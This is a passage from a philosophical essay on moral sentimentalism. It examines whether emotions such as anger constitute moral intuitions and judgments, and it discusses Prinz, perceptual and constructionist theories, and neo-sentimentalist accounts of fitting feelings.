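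These results are strong evidence against the idea that each emotion has one bodily pattern that recurs across people and situations, but weaker evidence against the idea that one person's body distinguishes anger from fear on a particular occasion. The program worked with group averages from laboratories that had measured different things, and the researchers had to estimate many missing values. Other researchers had told emotions apart by their bodily patterns in some single experiments, but Siegel and colleagues point out that two of these experiments found different patterns even though they used the same films and music.

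An earlier review by Sylvia Kreibig seems to conflict with the meta-analysis. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, Kreibig examined 134 studies and found that in most of them anger changed bodily measures in a consistent way, such as by raising heart rate. But a consistent response to anger need not be specific to anger, since the heart also speeds up in fear.

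What people report feeling in their bodies might support Prinz's view better than instrument recordings do. *Role of interoceptive accuracy in topographical changes in emotion-induced bodily sensations* reports that group-averaged maps of felt sensations differed between emotions. People felt anger and fear in their fists, fear but not anger in their lower legs and feet, and disgust along the digestive tract. These differences could partly reflect what people have learned to say about emotions.

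Prinz accepts that we have more emotions than distinct bodily patterns, and that anger and indignation may share one. He distinguishes them by their "calibration files", which are collections of ideas, memories and images that can trigger the bodily state. The file for indignation contains ideas about injustice. The less specific the bodily patterns turn out to be, the more his theory depends on these files.

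### Perceiving, feeling towards and taking an attitude

Perceptual theorists such as Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet hold that emotions are themselves experiences of value. In *The Receptive Theory*, Tappolet (2023) gives the example of a friend, François, who makes fun of someone's fear of bears. Anger at François is, on this theory, an experience of him as offensive, and Leah's anger is likewise an experience of the shopkeeper as offensive. Having such an experience does not require the concept of an offence. Deonna and Teroni (2025), in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?*, similarly hold that someone can be angry at unjust treatment without having mastered the concept of injustice. The perceptual theory fits better than the others with the view that intuitions are appearances, because it treats anger as a way that conduct appears to someone.

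Tappolet lists ten similarities between emotions and sense perceptions, but also twelve differences. For example, emotions have no sense organ. They also need a cognitive base, so Leah has to see, hear or imagine what the shopkeeper did before she can be angry about it. People can be angry about fictional events, which cannot cause anything. And it makes sense to ask Leah why she is angry, but not why she sees the note as brown. Tappolet used to reply that some of these differences are superficial and that we should understand perception more broadly. She now thinks it better to drop the claim that emotions are perceptions in the strict sense. Her new model is based on how pigeons count, which is by using analog representations, in which some magnitude, such as a rate of neural firing, varies with the number represented. These representations are not tied to any one sense and don't require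 a stimulus to be present. She argues that emotions could represent values in a similar way. This change makes little difference to the sentimentalist, since the shopkeeper's conduct can still appear offensive to Leah.

Another objection to the perceptual theory, that an emotion feels like a response, matters more for intuitions. *Honing the Haptics of the Heart* defends the theory against it. Leah's anger may seem to her to be a reaction to the offence and not her way of discovering it. If she had to notice the offence before she could react to it, then her intuition was the noticing and not the anger that followed.

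Peter Goldie thought philosophers were wrong to divide an emotion into a thought about the world and a sensation in the body. He described a "feeling towards", in which one thinks of something with feeling. For example, someone who knows that ice is dangerous may fall on it and afterwards think of its danger in a new way. She has not learned a new fact, and the change is more than a bodily sensation added to the old thought. Leah's anger would likewise be a way of thinking about what the shopkeeper did, different from that of an inspector who calmly records the same transaction. This describes the experience well, but Goldie treats the directedness of the feeling as basic rather than explaining it through something simpler.

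Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni also hold that emotions are attitudes we take with our bodies. They locate the evaluation in the attitude, not in what the attitude is about. The belief that it is raining is correct only if it is true, but having the belief does not involve the further thought that it is true. Similarly, Leah's anger is about the shopkeeper giving the wrong change, and it is correct only if his conduct is offensive. The anger itself is her felt readiness to oppose him. Her intuition would then be a felt stance towards his conduct. It is harder to see how this stance makes the conduct seem wrong to her, as an appearance should.

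### Constructed emotions

Constructionists such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett deny that anger has its own mechanism. In *A Constructionist Review of Morality and Emotions*, Cameron, Lindquist and Gray (2015) explain that people build emotions from core affect and conceptual knowledge. Core affect is a general bodily state that feels more or less pleasant and more or less agitated. Leah is unpleasantly agitated, and her state becomes anger when her knowledge about offences is active. If her knowledge about dangers were active instead, much the same agitation could become fear. Cameron, Lindquist and Gray also reviewed the evidence that particular emotions belong to particular moral topics, such as anger to harm and disgust to impurity, and found little support for exclusive links. *How to think about emotion and morality* describes a constructionist theory in which moral judgment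 combines a norm violation, negative affect and perceived harm.

Constructionism predicts the variation that Siegel and colleagues found, but is also hard to refute with this kind of evidence. They say that even if the program had identified each emotion by a distinct pattern, the pattern might have been a statistical summary that matched no actual episode. They also acknowledge that few studies varied the situation finely enough to test whether bodily changes follow its demands.

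### Circular or empty

Sentimentalists want Leah's anger to explain why the shopkeeper's conduct seems wrong to her, but they face a dilemma. If her anger already includes the thought that he wronged the blind man, it presupposes the verdict it was supposed to explain. If it is a bare sensation, like indigestion, she can't learn anything about his conduct from it.

Judgment theories make the explanation circular. Saying that Leah judges the conduct wrong because she is angry amounts to saying that she judges it wrong because she judges it wrong. A sentimentalist therefore cannot use Solomon's or Nussbaum's theory in this way, though this is no objection to either as a theory of emotion. James's theory avoids the circularity but leaves the anger without content. James can add that Leah also sees what happens at the till, but then her anger contributes only agitation.

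Appraisal theorists can reply that recognising a broken rule is not yet judging an act morally wrong. Leah might notice the shopkeeper deliberately giving the wrong change, just as she might notice an illegal move in chess, and her feeling could then make the breach seem morally wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Hume in defending sentimentalism along these lines. This reply works only if the last of Scherer's checks has no moral content. If that check assesses whether the conduct was unjust, the moral judgment again comes before the feeling.

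According to constructionists, knowledge about offences helps turn agitation into anger, so anger cannot be the original source of that knowledge. They can say that anger and the moral judgment form together from shared ingredients. Affect would still contribute to the judgment, but anger would not explain it.

Prinz has a direct answer to the charge of emptiness, because a state whose function is to detect offences is about offences. Anger could plausibly have acquired such a function. Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, reports Robert Frank's argument that people known for angrily pursuing cheats, even when this leaves them worse off, are less likely to be cheated. Prinz has more trouble with circularity. Theurer objects that a person's body cannot react to a snake as a danger unless something has already assessed the snake as dangerous. Ramirez makes a similar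 point about sadness, which Prinz thinks detects losses. Losing a friend saddens us but losing a nickel does not, so something must first pick out the losses that matter. Leah's body must likewise respond to cheating and not to every mistake in arithmetic.

Prinz assigns this sorting to the calibration file, which he does not count as part of the emotion. That may work for simple anger, if images of snatching or of a cheated person's face can set it off. It works less well for indignation, because if ideas about injustice have to trigger the bodily state, Leah has already classed the conduct as unjust before she feels anything. Prinz needs to explain those ideas without presupposing moral concepts, and he tries to build moral concepts from dispositions to feel.

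Ballard (2024), in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, argues that Prinz's answer to the charge of emptiness is incomplete. Prinz compares emotions to the beeps of a car's radar detector, where any other sound would have worked as well. Ballard thinks that feelings suit the values they represent. He imagines a creature that photographs mountains and sincerely calls them beautiful, but whose awe feels like our revulsion. The creature behaves appropriately, but its feeling doesn't seem to suit the beauty. It would also be odd for an experience that felt like relief to represent an injustice. Some philosophers would say such creatures are impossible because revulsion is partly an urge to get away. Ballard replies that feeling can occur without motivation, as when readers of *Anna Karenina* pity Anna without being moved to help her.

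Perceptual theorists can avoid the dilemma most neatly. The cognitive base gives Leah only the non-moral facts, such as which note the man handed over and what he got back. Her anger presents the conduct as offensive without using the concept of wrongness, so it is neither a moral judgment nor a mere sensation. But perceptual theorists still need to explain why anger presents conduct as offensive rather than, say, dangerous or beautiful. Ballard says that Prinz is the only one of them to have attempted this. Deonna and Teroni face the related question of why the stance of anger is correct only towards offences. Until someone answers these questions, such theories show how anger could avoid the dilemma, but not that it does.

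Even a successful answer would connect anger only with offensiveness, and people do not think that everything offensive is morally wrong. Kauppinen suggests that anger might become moral when it is felt from a shared point of view. Someone who resents a partner for not doing his share assumes that he would be upset with her if she had done the same, while someone who is indignant assumes that anyone in the group would feel as she does. Leah's anger would be moral because she feels it from this shared point of view, and she need not first think that the shopkeeper acted wrongly. But if she is only predicting what others would feel, the anger of a crowd united by prejudice would also count as moral. If she thinks that they ought to feel it, her anger again contains a judgment about what is right.

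## Prinz: moral concepts built from dispositions to feel

Prinz takes anger to be the perception of a bodily state that detects offences. To explain what makes anger moral, he argues in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) that we morally disapprove of something only if we are disposed to blame both others and ourselves for it. The idea of eating insect grubs disgusts many people, and babies who cry on aeroplanes irritate them, but few would say that eating grubs or crying is wrong. By contrast, an adult who makes a scene on an aeroplane makes us angry, and we would feel guilty if we had made the scene ourselves.

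On this account, Leah's anger at the shopkeeper is moral if she would feel guilty about short-changing a blind man herself. She need not think that others ought to share her anger. Prinz takes guilt to be a kind of sadness, and shame to be an intense and painful form of embarrassment. A child may at first be sad about the trouble that refusing to share brings her. Once the refusal itself makes her sad, she feels guilt. If he is right, people can feel guilty before they have the concept of wrongness. Guilt then need not contain the thought that one has done wrong, as it may seem to, and the circularity does not return. But sadness about an act that hurts someone does not seem to be enough for guilt. A nurse who gives a frightened child an injection may be sad to hurt him without feeling guilty.

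### Moral rules as stored sentiments

Prinz describes sentiments as dispositions to feel emotions, stored in long-term memory. On his account, a moral rule against stealing is a disposition to be angry at thieves and to feel guilty about one's own thefts. A moral judgment is an emotion that expresses such a sentiment on a particular occasion. If Leah feels guilty when she remembers cheating a customer, her guilt is her judgment that she acted wrongly.

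Which emotion a person feels depends on what kind of rule someone has broken and who broke it. Prinz starts from a model by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues that pairs anger, contempt and disgust with different kinds of offence. He then adds the emotions people feel when they, or those they love, are the offenders:

| Offence against | By a stranger | By oneself | By a loved one |
|---|---|---|---|
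| Persons | Anger | Guilt | Hurt |
| The community | Contempt | Guilt or shame | Hurt and shame |
| The natural order | Disgust | Shame | Shame |

For example, a father whose son has vandalised public property with a gang may feel both let down by him and ashamed in front of the neighbours. Prinz also lists emotions of praise, such as admiration and gratitude, but gives them a smaller role because people expect decent behaviour and rarely praise anyone for not stealing. The pairing of emotions with offences is the weakest part of the scheme, since Cameron, Lindquist and Gray found little support for exclusive links between them. Prinz could give up the pairing and keep the rest of his theory. A sentiment against theft could produce anger in one person and contempt in another, provided each would also blame himself if he stole.

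Prinz uses a thought experiment to argue that ordinary moral concepts depend on emotions. He imagines a brilliant woman called Moral Mary, who has no moral emotions but has mastered the ethical theories of Kant and Mill. She can tell which actions maximise happiness, but Prinz thinks she does not know what people ordinarily mean by "wrong". He then supposes that she acquires empathy, and begins to feel guilty when she fails to maximise happiness and angry when others fail. He says we would then agree that she believes it is wrong not to maximise happiness. She can still wonder whether it really is wrong, but not whether she regards it as wrong.

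Most readers will probably share Prinz's reaction to the second half of the story. But we usually work out what people believe partly from what they feel, so Mary's guilt may be good evidence of a moral belief without being that belief. Prinz's conclusion is also limited to the standard concept of wrongness, the one people normally learn and teach. He says that Mary lacks this concept at first, but he does not rule out other ways of thinking about morality without emotions.

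### Facts that depend on the judge

Prinz thinks that moral judgments can be true. He starts by comparing wrongness to colour, drawing on John Locke's account of colour. On this comparison, an action is wrong if it causes disapproval in normal observers under certain conditions. Prinz then drops the conditions, because a person can have a sentiment against killing regardless of how often, or in what circumstances, the thought of killing makes her angry. He also drops the word "normal", because people who make moral judgments tend to count themselves and those like them as normal. On the resulting definition, an action is wrong if there is an observer who has a sentiment of disapproval towards it.

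Taken literally, this definition would make an action wrong if anyone anywhere disapproved of it, and often right as well. It makes sense only if the action is wrong relative to the observer who disapproves, so Ramirez calls the theory "speaker relative Sentimentalism". Prinz accepts this relativism. He argues that sentiments differ between and within cultures, even among people who reason well and agree on the facts, and that if sentiments determine what is wrong, the same action can be wrong for one person and not for another. The theory allows for a single morality, since everyone might come to have the same sentiments, but Prinz does not expect that to happen.

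On Prinz's view, emotions and sentiments represent different things. A phobic passenger's fear represents the flight as dangerous, which is mistaken if the flight is safe. Her phobia represents flying as scary, which is correct because flying does scare her. A sentiment against theft likewise represents theft as having the power to arouse blame in the person who has the sentiment. This explains why basic moral truths can seem obvious without argument. To find out that killing is wrong, a person only has to notice how she feels about it. But she learns only that killing is wrong relative to herself, and she needs other evidence to know whether it is wrong relative to anyone else.

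Prinz's theory also makes it hard to see how someone's deepest moral reactions could be mistaken. Alves (2013), in *Are Emotions Necessary and Sufficient for Making Moral Judgments?*, discusses Prinz's example of a man who was brought up to think homosexuality wrong and has changed his mind, but still feels the old disapproval. Prinz says that the man now has a further sentiment, directed at this disapproval, and is trying to rid himself of the disapproval. Alves objects that the old disapproval still counts as correct on Prinz's theory, because the man does have the sentiment. It is natural to say that homosexuality still seems wrong to the man although he judges that it isn't, but Prinz cannot easily say this because he treats the emotion as the judgment. He has the same difficulty with the utilitarian who favours pushing the man off the footbridge but feels that it is wrong.

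### From "necessary and sufficient" to "constituted"

Prinz's main argument for identifying moral judgments with emotions is empirical. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets it out as follows:

1. Emotions are necessary for moral judgment.
2. Emotions are sufficient for moral judgment.
3. If emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, they constitute moral judgments.
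4. So emotions constitute moral judgments.

Prinz supports the first premise with evidence from psychopaths and people with certain kinds of brain damage, who have blunted emotions and seem to make abnormal moral judgments. He supports the second with experiments in which hypnosis, dirty rooms or bitter drinks apparently made moral judgments harsher, and with cases of people who maintain a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it. Eggers disputes both sets of evidence, but his more fundamental criticism is that Prinz's conclusion would not follow even if the evidence were sound.

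The third premise is not a logical truth, and Prinz does not claim that it is. Lightning always produces thunder, and there is no thunder without lightning, but thunder does not consist of lightning. Prinz argues that the best explanation of the evidence is that emotions constitute moral judgments, so his argument depends on how well other explanations account for that evidence.

Eggers distinguishes two versions of Prinz's second premise. The strong version is that nobody can have certain emotions without making a moral judgment, and the weak version is that emotions can change moral judgments in combination with other causes. Experiments with dirty rooms and bitter drinks could support only the weak version. If a judgment were the emotion that influenced it, it would have to cause itself. Prinz can reply that the judgment is a different emotion from the one that influences it. Disgust at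 a smell in the room is incidental, meaning that its source is unrelated to the case, but it may strengthen a person's anger at the act she is judging. Her judgment would then be the anger. But Eggers notes that emotions also influence beliefs, as when fear makes a plane crash seem more likely, so the experiments do not show that the judgment is an emotion.

Eggers also argues that the evidence for the two premises concerns different emotions. Researchers usually explain psychopaths' poor judgment by their lack of empathy and compassion, whereas the experiments induced disgust, anger or happiness. Showing that one group of emotions is necessary and that another can influence judgments does not show that any emotion is both necessary and sufficient. Prinz can partly answer this objection, because he attributes psychopathy to a general deficit in emotions, including fear, sadness, guilt and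 shame. But the broader the deficit, the harder it is to tell which missing emotion impairs psychopaths' judgment, or whether their problems with planning and self-control impair it instead.

A further criticism is that if some moral judgments consist of anger, others of disgust and others of happiness, sentimentalists must explain why all of these are moral judgments when most anger, disgust and happiness is not. Prinz has a fuller answer than Eggers allows. He counts anger and disgust as moral judgments when they express sentiments that also dispose people to guilt or shame. This explains what the negative judgments have in common, but not what they share with happiness at a good deed.

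Prinz's answer creates a problem for his evidence, however. Alves imagines John, who condemns a character in a story because hypnosis has made him feel disgust. When the researchers tell John this, he sticks to his verdict only because he still feels disgusted. Alves denies that John is making a genuine moral judgment, because people who make moral judgments assume there are reasons for them, even if they can't say what those reasons are. Prinz could agree about John for a different reason, since hypnotic disgust need not express any stored sentiment. But then experiments that induce such disgust don't show that emotions are sufficient for moral judgment. If Prinz says instead that John's disgust is a moral judgment, he has to accept that someone can judge an act wrong while knowing that his only basis is disgust caused by hypnosis.

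Hanno Sauer, who defends an argument similar to Prinz's, tries to exclude cases like John's. He holds that an emotional response counts as a moral judgment only if the person could endorse how it arose, given full information and rationality. Eggers replies that if moral judgments are the emotions people would have under those conditions, actual people may make none. If they are instead actual emotions that survive reflection, people can find out only afterwards whether they made one. Requiring people to also believe that the emotion will survive reflection solves this problem, but Eggers then asks why that belief alone should not count as the moral judgment.

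### Whether the link could be merely causal

Some philosophers object that no experiment could establish Prinz's conclusion. Adina Roskies accepts that brain areas involved in moral judgment normally send signals to areas involved in emotion, but says that this link is causal and contingent, since human brains could have been wired differently. Prinz's defenders can reply that people discover what things consist of by investigating them. Chemists found out that water is H₂O by experiment, not by analysing the word "water", and psychologists might likewise find out that moral judgments are emotions.

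This is a good answer to the claim that the question is purely conceptual, but it does not make the causal explanation less likely. To tell whether emotions constitute moral judgments or only cause them, we need cases in which the two views predict different things. Lifelong psychopaths may not help with this. If emotions constitute moral judgments, people who have never had the emotions will not make the judgments. But the same may be true if emotions are only the usual cause of moral beliefs, just as people who have never seen colours may lack many beliefs about them. The drug that removes Anna's indignation would be more informative, because a belief caused by her indignation could outlast it.

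### Calm judgments and conditionals

People often say, without feeling anything, that tax evasion is wrong. Prinz can reply that a calm speaker still has the relevant sentiment and is reporting a moral rule she holds. This explains how she can be sincere, but it means that people can think something is wrong without feeling an emotion. On Prinz's own definition, the calm speaker is not making a moral judgment at that moment.

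Prinz also suggests that anyone who calls actions wrong without even a disposition to feel anything about them may be having a different kind of thought from an ordinary moral judgment. That may be so, but sentimentalists would need independent evidence of this difference. Otherwise, no finding could count against the first premise.

Moral words inside conditionals raise a related difficulty, which the philosopher Peter Geach pressed against earlier theories that treated moral language as an expression of feeling. Consider this argument:

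- If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong.
- Lying is wrong.
- So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

Someone can accept the first line without disapproving of lying. If "wrong" expresses disapproval in the second line but not in the first, the word changes meaning and the argument is invalid. Prinz avoids this result because he thinks moral judgments also describe the world. On his view, "lying is wrong" means in both lines that lying has the power to arouse blame, so the argument is as valid as one about colours.

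Prinz can therefore explain the logic of moral arguments, but his explanation somewhat weakens the claim that moral thoughts consist of emotions. A person who wonders whether lying is wrong, and reasons about what would follow if it were, uses the concept of wrongness without feeling angry or guilty about lying. Prinz then needs to explain why she must feel something when she concludes that lying is wrong. He can plausibly say that the concept draws on her stored sentiment in both cases, but this ties moral thinking more closely to a disposition than to any present feeling.

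### Disagreement and the colour analogy

Suppose one person says honour killing is a duty and another says it is wrong. On Prinz's theory both may be speaking truly, so the theory faces the same objection as Hume's claim that someone who calls an action vicious reports her own feeling of blame. A relativist can reply that many moral disputes are partly about facts, such as what a practice does to its victims. Even when two people agree on the facts, their attitudes conflict, because one wants to prevent what the other wants to require. This conflict explains why they go on arguing, but not why each thinks the other has said something false.

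Joshua Gert uses the comparison with colour against Prinz. People's colour vision varies, but Gert is not persuaded that this makes colours relative to the observer. We ordinarily say that a colour-blind man cannot see the difference in colour between tomatoes and leaves, not that they are the same colour for him. If morality resembles colour in this respect, we could say that someone who feels nothing about torture misses its wrongness, rather than that torture is not wrong for him.

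Prinz's best reply is that people agree far more about colours than about morality, so the majority's colour vision gives us a standard that their moral feelings do not. Gert complains that Prinz relies heavily on cannibalism and sexual morality, which makes much of his evidence less relevant. Views on unprovoked killing within one's own community vary much less. Prinz's explanation is that no society could last long without forbidding such killing. This does not require an objective moral fact, but it does not exclude one either. The colour analogy therefore gives relativists less support than they might expect, though it cannot refute them where people's sentiments diverge.

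### Moral judgments as beliefs about what feelings represent

Neil Sinhababu also compares moral judgments with colour judgments, but he concludes that they are beliefs. Koh (2019), in *Feeling Good*, explains and defends Sinhababu's theory, experientialism. It holds that moral concepts apply to whatever accurate moral feelings objectively represent. Good states of affairs are those that accurate hope and delight represent, and bad ones are those that accurate horror and sorrow represent. Moral feelings typically cause moral beliefs, as seeing a green surface causes the belief that it is green. For example, guilt about lying to a friend causes the belief that doing so is wrong.

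The comparison counts against Prinz's claim that moral judgments are emotions. Blind people can judge that grass is green because others have told them so, and their judgment is not a visual experience. Koh thinks a psychopath could similarly gain moral knowledge from people who have moral feelings, without fully grasping the concepts involved. Calm judgments and conditionals are also easier to explain if moral judgments are beliefs, since people can hold a belief without feeling anything and can consider what would follow if it were true.

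Prinz can readily explain why moral judgments so often move people to act, because emotions motivate. Sinhababu attributes the motivation to a desire contained in the emotional disposition that causes the moral belief. Someone who feels guilty about lying to a friend comes to believe that it is wrong and is also averse to doing it again. The belief alone does not motivate her, so a person who has only the belief may be indifferent to it. His account fits the common connection between judgment and motivation and allows for exceptions.

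Sinhababu also rejects relativism. He imagines aliens whose colour experiences are the reverse of ours and who admire those who torture the young to death. He finds it plausible that their colour beliefs are free from error, but less plausible that their moral beliefs are. If moral beliefs are about objective facts, people from different cultures can contradict one another. But experientialists must then explain what makes a moral feeling accurate. They can't check feelings against people's moral beliefs, since the feelings caused those beliefs. The theory also doesn't guarantee that any moral feeling is accurate, since, as Koh notes, an error theorist could accept the theory and hold that moral feelings represent something that does not exist.

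Eggers prefers another view on which moral judgments are beliefs, in this case beliefs about whether certain overriding desires are justifiable. He classifies the view as rationalist even though the beliefs are about desires. He argues that it explains the same experimental results as Prinz's theory, because people's feelings will influence their beliefs about what they would be justified in feeling or wanting. A sentimentalist could accept either his view or Sinhababu's and still hold that moral intuitions are emotions, since both views are about judgments.

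## Neo-sentimentalism: judging which feelings are fitting

The man in Prinz's example still feels the disapproval of homosexuality he grew up with, but he thinks this feeling is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, on theories like Prinz's, people would correct moral errors through better introspection.

In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that to judge an act wrong is to believe that any ideal observer would react against it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. A man who feels disapproval of homosexuality can therefore call his feeling mistaken if he believes that such an observer would not share it. Mark Johnston objects that saying how people would value something under special conditions describes it without commending it. Richard Joyce adds that someone could care as little about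 an ideal observer's disapproval as about the mockery of drunken Vikings.

Neo-sentimentalists instead hold that to judge an act wrong is to judge that it merits disapproval, whether or not it causes any. The man can then feel disapproval of homosexuality while denying that it merits disapproval. In denying this, he takes a position on how to feel rather than predicting how an observer would react.

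### Responses that things merit

David Wiggins and John McDowell developed accounts of this kind in the 1980s. They kept the comparison of values with colours but argued that an admirable person has to deserve admiration, whereas a red thing only has to look red.

McDowell's *Projection and Truth in Ethics* (1988) argues against Simon Blackburn's view that we project our feelings onto a world without values and then talk as if the values were there. McDowell thinks something like this may be true of nausea, because we can say what nausea is without mentioning that anything is nauseating. Amusement is harder to treat this way. It is not simply an inclination to laugh, since embarrassed people laugh too, and perhaps we can identify it only as finding something funny. If so, we cannot explain the idea of the funny as a projection of amusement. Blackburn offered a choice between values as the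 parents of our sentiments and values as their children. McDowell suggests that they could be siblings, with neither coming first.

McDowell has no formula for deciding what merits a response. He thinks we improve our moral judgments by criticising some in the light of others. The man who doubts his disapproval of homosexuality can ask whether it harms or degrades anyone, and he will need other moral concepts to answer. McDowell admits such efforts could fail. Alasdair MacIntyre fears that our moral vocabulary has become so crude that we can no longer distinguish giving people reasons from manipulating them. McDowell accepts that moral truth would be out of reach in such a culture. His account explains how the man can correct a feeling, but it does not guarantee that people with different upbringings will correct theirs in the same direction.

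### Gibbard on guilt and resentment

Allan Gibbard's 1990 analysis specifies guilt and resentment rather than the vaguer "disapproval." On his account, to think that stealing is wrong is to think it rational for people to feel guilty about stealing and to resent others who steal, unless something such as ignorance or force excuses them. These feelings distinguish moral wrongness from other faults. We may think a clumsy painting merits distaste, but we don't think the painter should feel guilty about it.

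For Gibbard, to think a feeling rational is to accept norms that permit it, not to ascribe a property to it. Accepting a norm is a distinct state of mind, not a kind of belief. It is a tendency to act and feel in ways that one is prepared to avow in discussion. Gibbard thinks this tendency evolved because it helped people coordinate through language. The utilitarian who reads the footbridge case may feel indignant at the man who pushes, but the norms she accepts do not permit resentment of him. She therefore does not judge the push wrong, although she feels much the same as someone who does.

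McDowell and Gibbard disagree about what a moral judgment is. McDowell thinks it is a belief that an act merits a response, and that it can be true in the ordinary way. Gibbard thinks it is the acceptance of a norm. He can more easily explain why moral judgments motivate people, since accepting a norm involves a tendency to act on it. But he faces Geach's problem about conditionals, because he does not think that moral judgments describe acts.

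Gibbard also needs to say what makes a feeling rational in the relevant sense, because good reasons for a feeling can have nothing to do with whether its target deserves it.

### Fitting feelings and feelings worth having

Suppose Leah's colleague gets a promotion that Leah wanted. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who introduced the label "neo-sentimentalism", hold that envy presents a rival as having something desirable that one lacks. The colleague has the promotion and Leah doesn't, so her envy is fitting. It may also be petty and bad for her. Those are reasons not to feel it, but they don't show that it misrepresents her situation.

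The philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen describe the opposite case, in which an evil demon threatens to strike Leah down unless she admires it for making the threat. She has an excellent reason to admire the demon, but it is not admirable. Philosophers call the threat the wrong kind of reason. If something merited admiration whenever there was sufficient reason to admire it, the demon would merit admiration. D'Arms and Jacobson therefore count only reasons that bear on whether the target has the features the emotion presents it as having.

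They use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that a feeling is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. For example, a racist joke may be funny even if nobody ought to be amused by it. Olson's (2023) review, also titled *Rational Sentimentalism*, describes their example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. They think his guilt is unfitting, since he did nothing wrong, but that he is admirable for feeling it.

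The distinction also applies to the footbridge case. A utilitarian may argue that indignation at the man who pushes is misguided because people prone to it will let five others die. This is a reason to wish people felt differently, but to show that the indignation is unfitting, she has to argue that the push is not an offence against the victim. Gibbard's account needs the same distinction. A family might adopt a norm against resentment because resentment makes its members miserable, but the norm would not make it permissible for them to lie to one another.

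It is not always clear which kind of reason someone is giving. D'Arms and Jacobson imagine Ben, who is ashamed of his parents because they were poor immigrants. Beth tells him that he cannot help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson call this the wrong kind of reason because it has no bearing on whether Ben's shame is accurate. Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, offers a more charitable reading, on which Beth may mean that someone whose self-esteem depended only on what he was responsible for would see his parents accurately and feel no shame. This reading is at least as natural, and it makes Beth's remark a claim about fit. The distinction between fit and propriety still holds, but people may have to settle some ethical questions before they can apply it.

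### Rational sentimentalism and its limits

In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), D'Arms and Jacobson develop their account for what they call sentimental values, such as the funny, the disgusting and the shameful. They give a provisional list of thirteen "natural emotions", including anger, guilt, envy and shame, which they believe occur in every culture. They identify most of these emotions by what they motivate people to do. Fear, for instance, motivates people to avoid a threat, whether by fleeing, freezing or kicking. D'Arms and Jacobson then interpret this behaviour, along with the emotion's typical triggers and how it feels, to work out how the emotion presents its target.

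In the book, D'Arms and Jacobson also argue that each natural emotion is sometimes fitting and then gives people real reasons. They appeal to human concerns that are deep, meaning that people could not give them up without great sacrifice, if at all, and wide, meaning that they are involved in many other commitments. They argue that anger is sometimes fitting because people have a deep and wide concern with what others do and why. Olson objects that hostility to outsiders may be just as deep and wide. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies, but Olson asks why it could not also undermine the desire for retaliation, which they take to be the goal of anger.

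Yao makes a similar objection. If someone sincerely wonders whether she is justified in caring about something, telling her that she already does and can't help it is hardly ever a good answer. Yao suggests a more modest argument, that a morality people can live by must take account of what they cannot change. That seems right, but it supports only limiting what we can demand of angry people, and does not show that the people they are angry with deserve the anger.

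D'Arms and Jacobson do not extend their account to moral wrongness, and their reason counts against Gibbard's view. They ask readers to assume that Agamemnon, in the Greek myth, did what he morally ought to do when he sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet would succeed at Troy. They argue that guilt would still be fitting because he betrayed her, so an act can merit guilt without being wrong. They conclude that to feel guilt is to see one's own act as either a personal betrayal or a wrong, and that guilt is fitting if the act is either one.

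Olson replies that a betrayal is always wrong in one respect, even if it is right all things considered. On this view, Agamemnon's guilt is fitting insofar as he killed his daughter and unfitting insofar as he saved the expedition, so fitting guilt still matches wrongness. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves open what someone judges when she decides that an act is wrong on balance. Gibbard's analysis also mentions resentment, but this does not help him much, because Iphigenia's resentment of her father would seem as fitting as his guilt.

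### Tappolet: fitting as accurate

Many philosophers take fittingness to be a matter of what people have reason to feel or ought to feel, but Tappolet takes it to be accuracy. In *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, Rossi and Tappolet defend the view that someone is admirable if and only if admiration for her is appropriate, and that admiration is appropriate when it represents her as she is. They find it natural to add that admiration is appropriate because she is admirable. Most neo-sentimentalists who offer an account of value itself say instead that she is admirable because it is fitting to admire her.

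Tappolet's version has a simple answer to the demon. Admiring the demon would represent it as admirable, which it isn't, and its threat doesn't change that. But feelings then have a smaller role than sentimentalists have usually wanted. Rossi and Tappolet hold that values are objective facts, which would exist whatever anyone felt. On their view, emotions explain how we come to think about these facts and discover them, but do not help to make anything valuable.

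Rossi and Tappolet also restrict their account to evaluative concepts, such as the admirable and the courageous. They say little about what is obligatory or forbidden, and give the prohibition on killing innocent people as an example of what they leave out. McDowell's lecture is also mainly about evaluations. Of these philosophers, Gibbard most directly analyzes the verdict that it is wrong to push the man, but Agamemnon's guilt is a problem for his analysis.

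### Where the intuition belongs

If neo-sentimentalists are right, Anna may both feel indignant at the man who pushes in the footbridge case and judge whether the push merits her indignation. If she decides that it does, she judges the push wrong. The utilitarian feels the same indignation but decides that the push doesn't merit it. A person can also make the judgment without feeling anything, as a tired magistrate may when she hears her tenth theft case in a day. Calm moral judgments are therefore much less of a problem for neo-sentimentalists than for Prinz.

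Neo-sentimentalism is a theory of judgments, and it allows more than one account of intuitions. The natural account is that Anna's intuition is her indignation, which her judgment endorses. But her intuition could instead be the impression that indignation would be fitting. That impression might be purely intellectual, so someone who denies that intuitions are emotions could accept everything Gibbard says about "wrong". To show that Anna's intuition is her indignation, a sentimentalist has to argue separately that her indignation makes the push seem wrong to her before she asks whether the indignation is fitting.

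Oliver-Skuse (2020), in *Not quite neo-sentimentalism*, connects feeling and judgment more closely, arguing that to have some evaluative concepts, a person must be rationally compelled to form evaluative beliefs in response to certain emotions. On this view, someone who understands the word "shameful" and is ashamed of what she did is under rational pressure to believe that it was shameful. A similar account of "wrong" would make feelings the normal starting point for moral judgments.

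### The circularity objection

If indignation presents the push as wrong, then it is fitting exactly when the push is wrong. Judging the push wrong would then mean judging that it merits a feeling that is fitting exactly when the push is wrong, and we would learn nothing about what "wrong" means. In *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, Howard Nye analyses morality in terms of fitting feelings. He expects perhaps the greatest opposition to come from philosophers who think that guilt already involves a judgment of blame.

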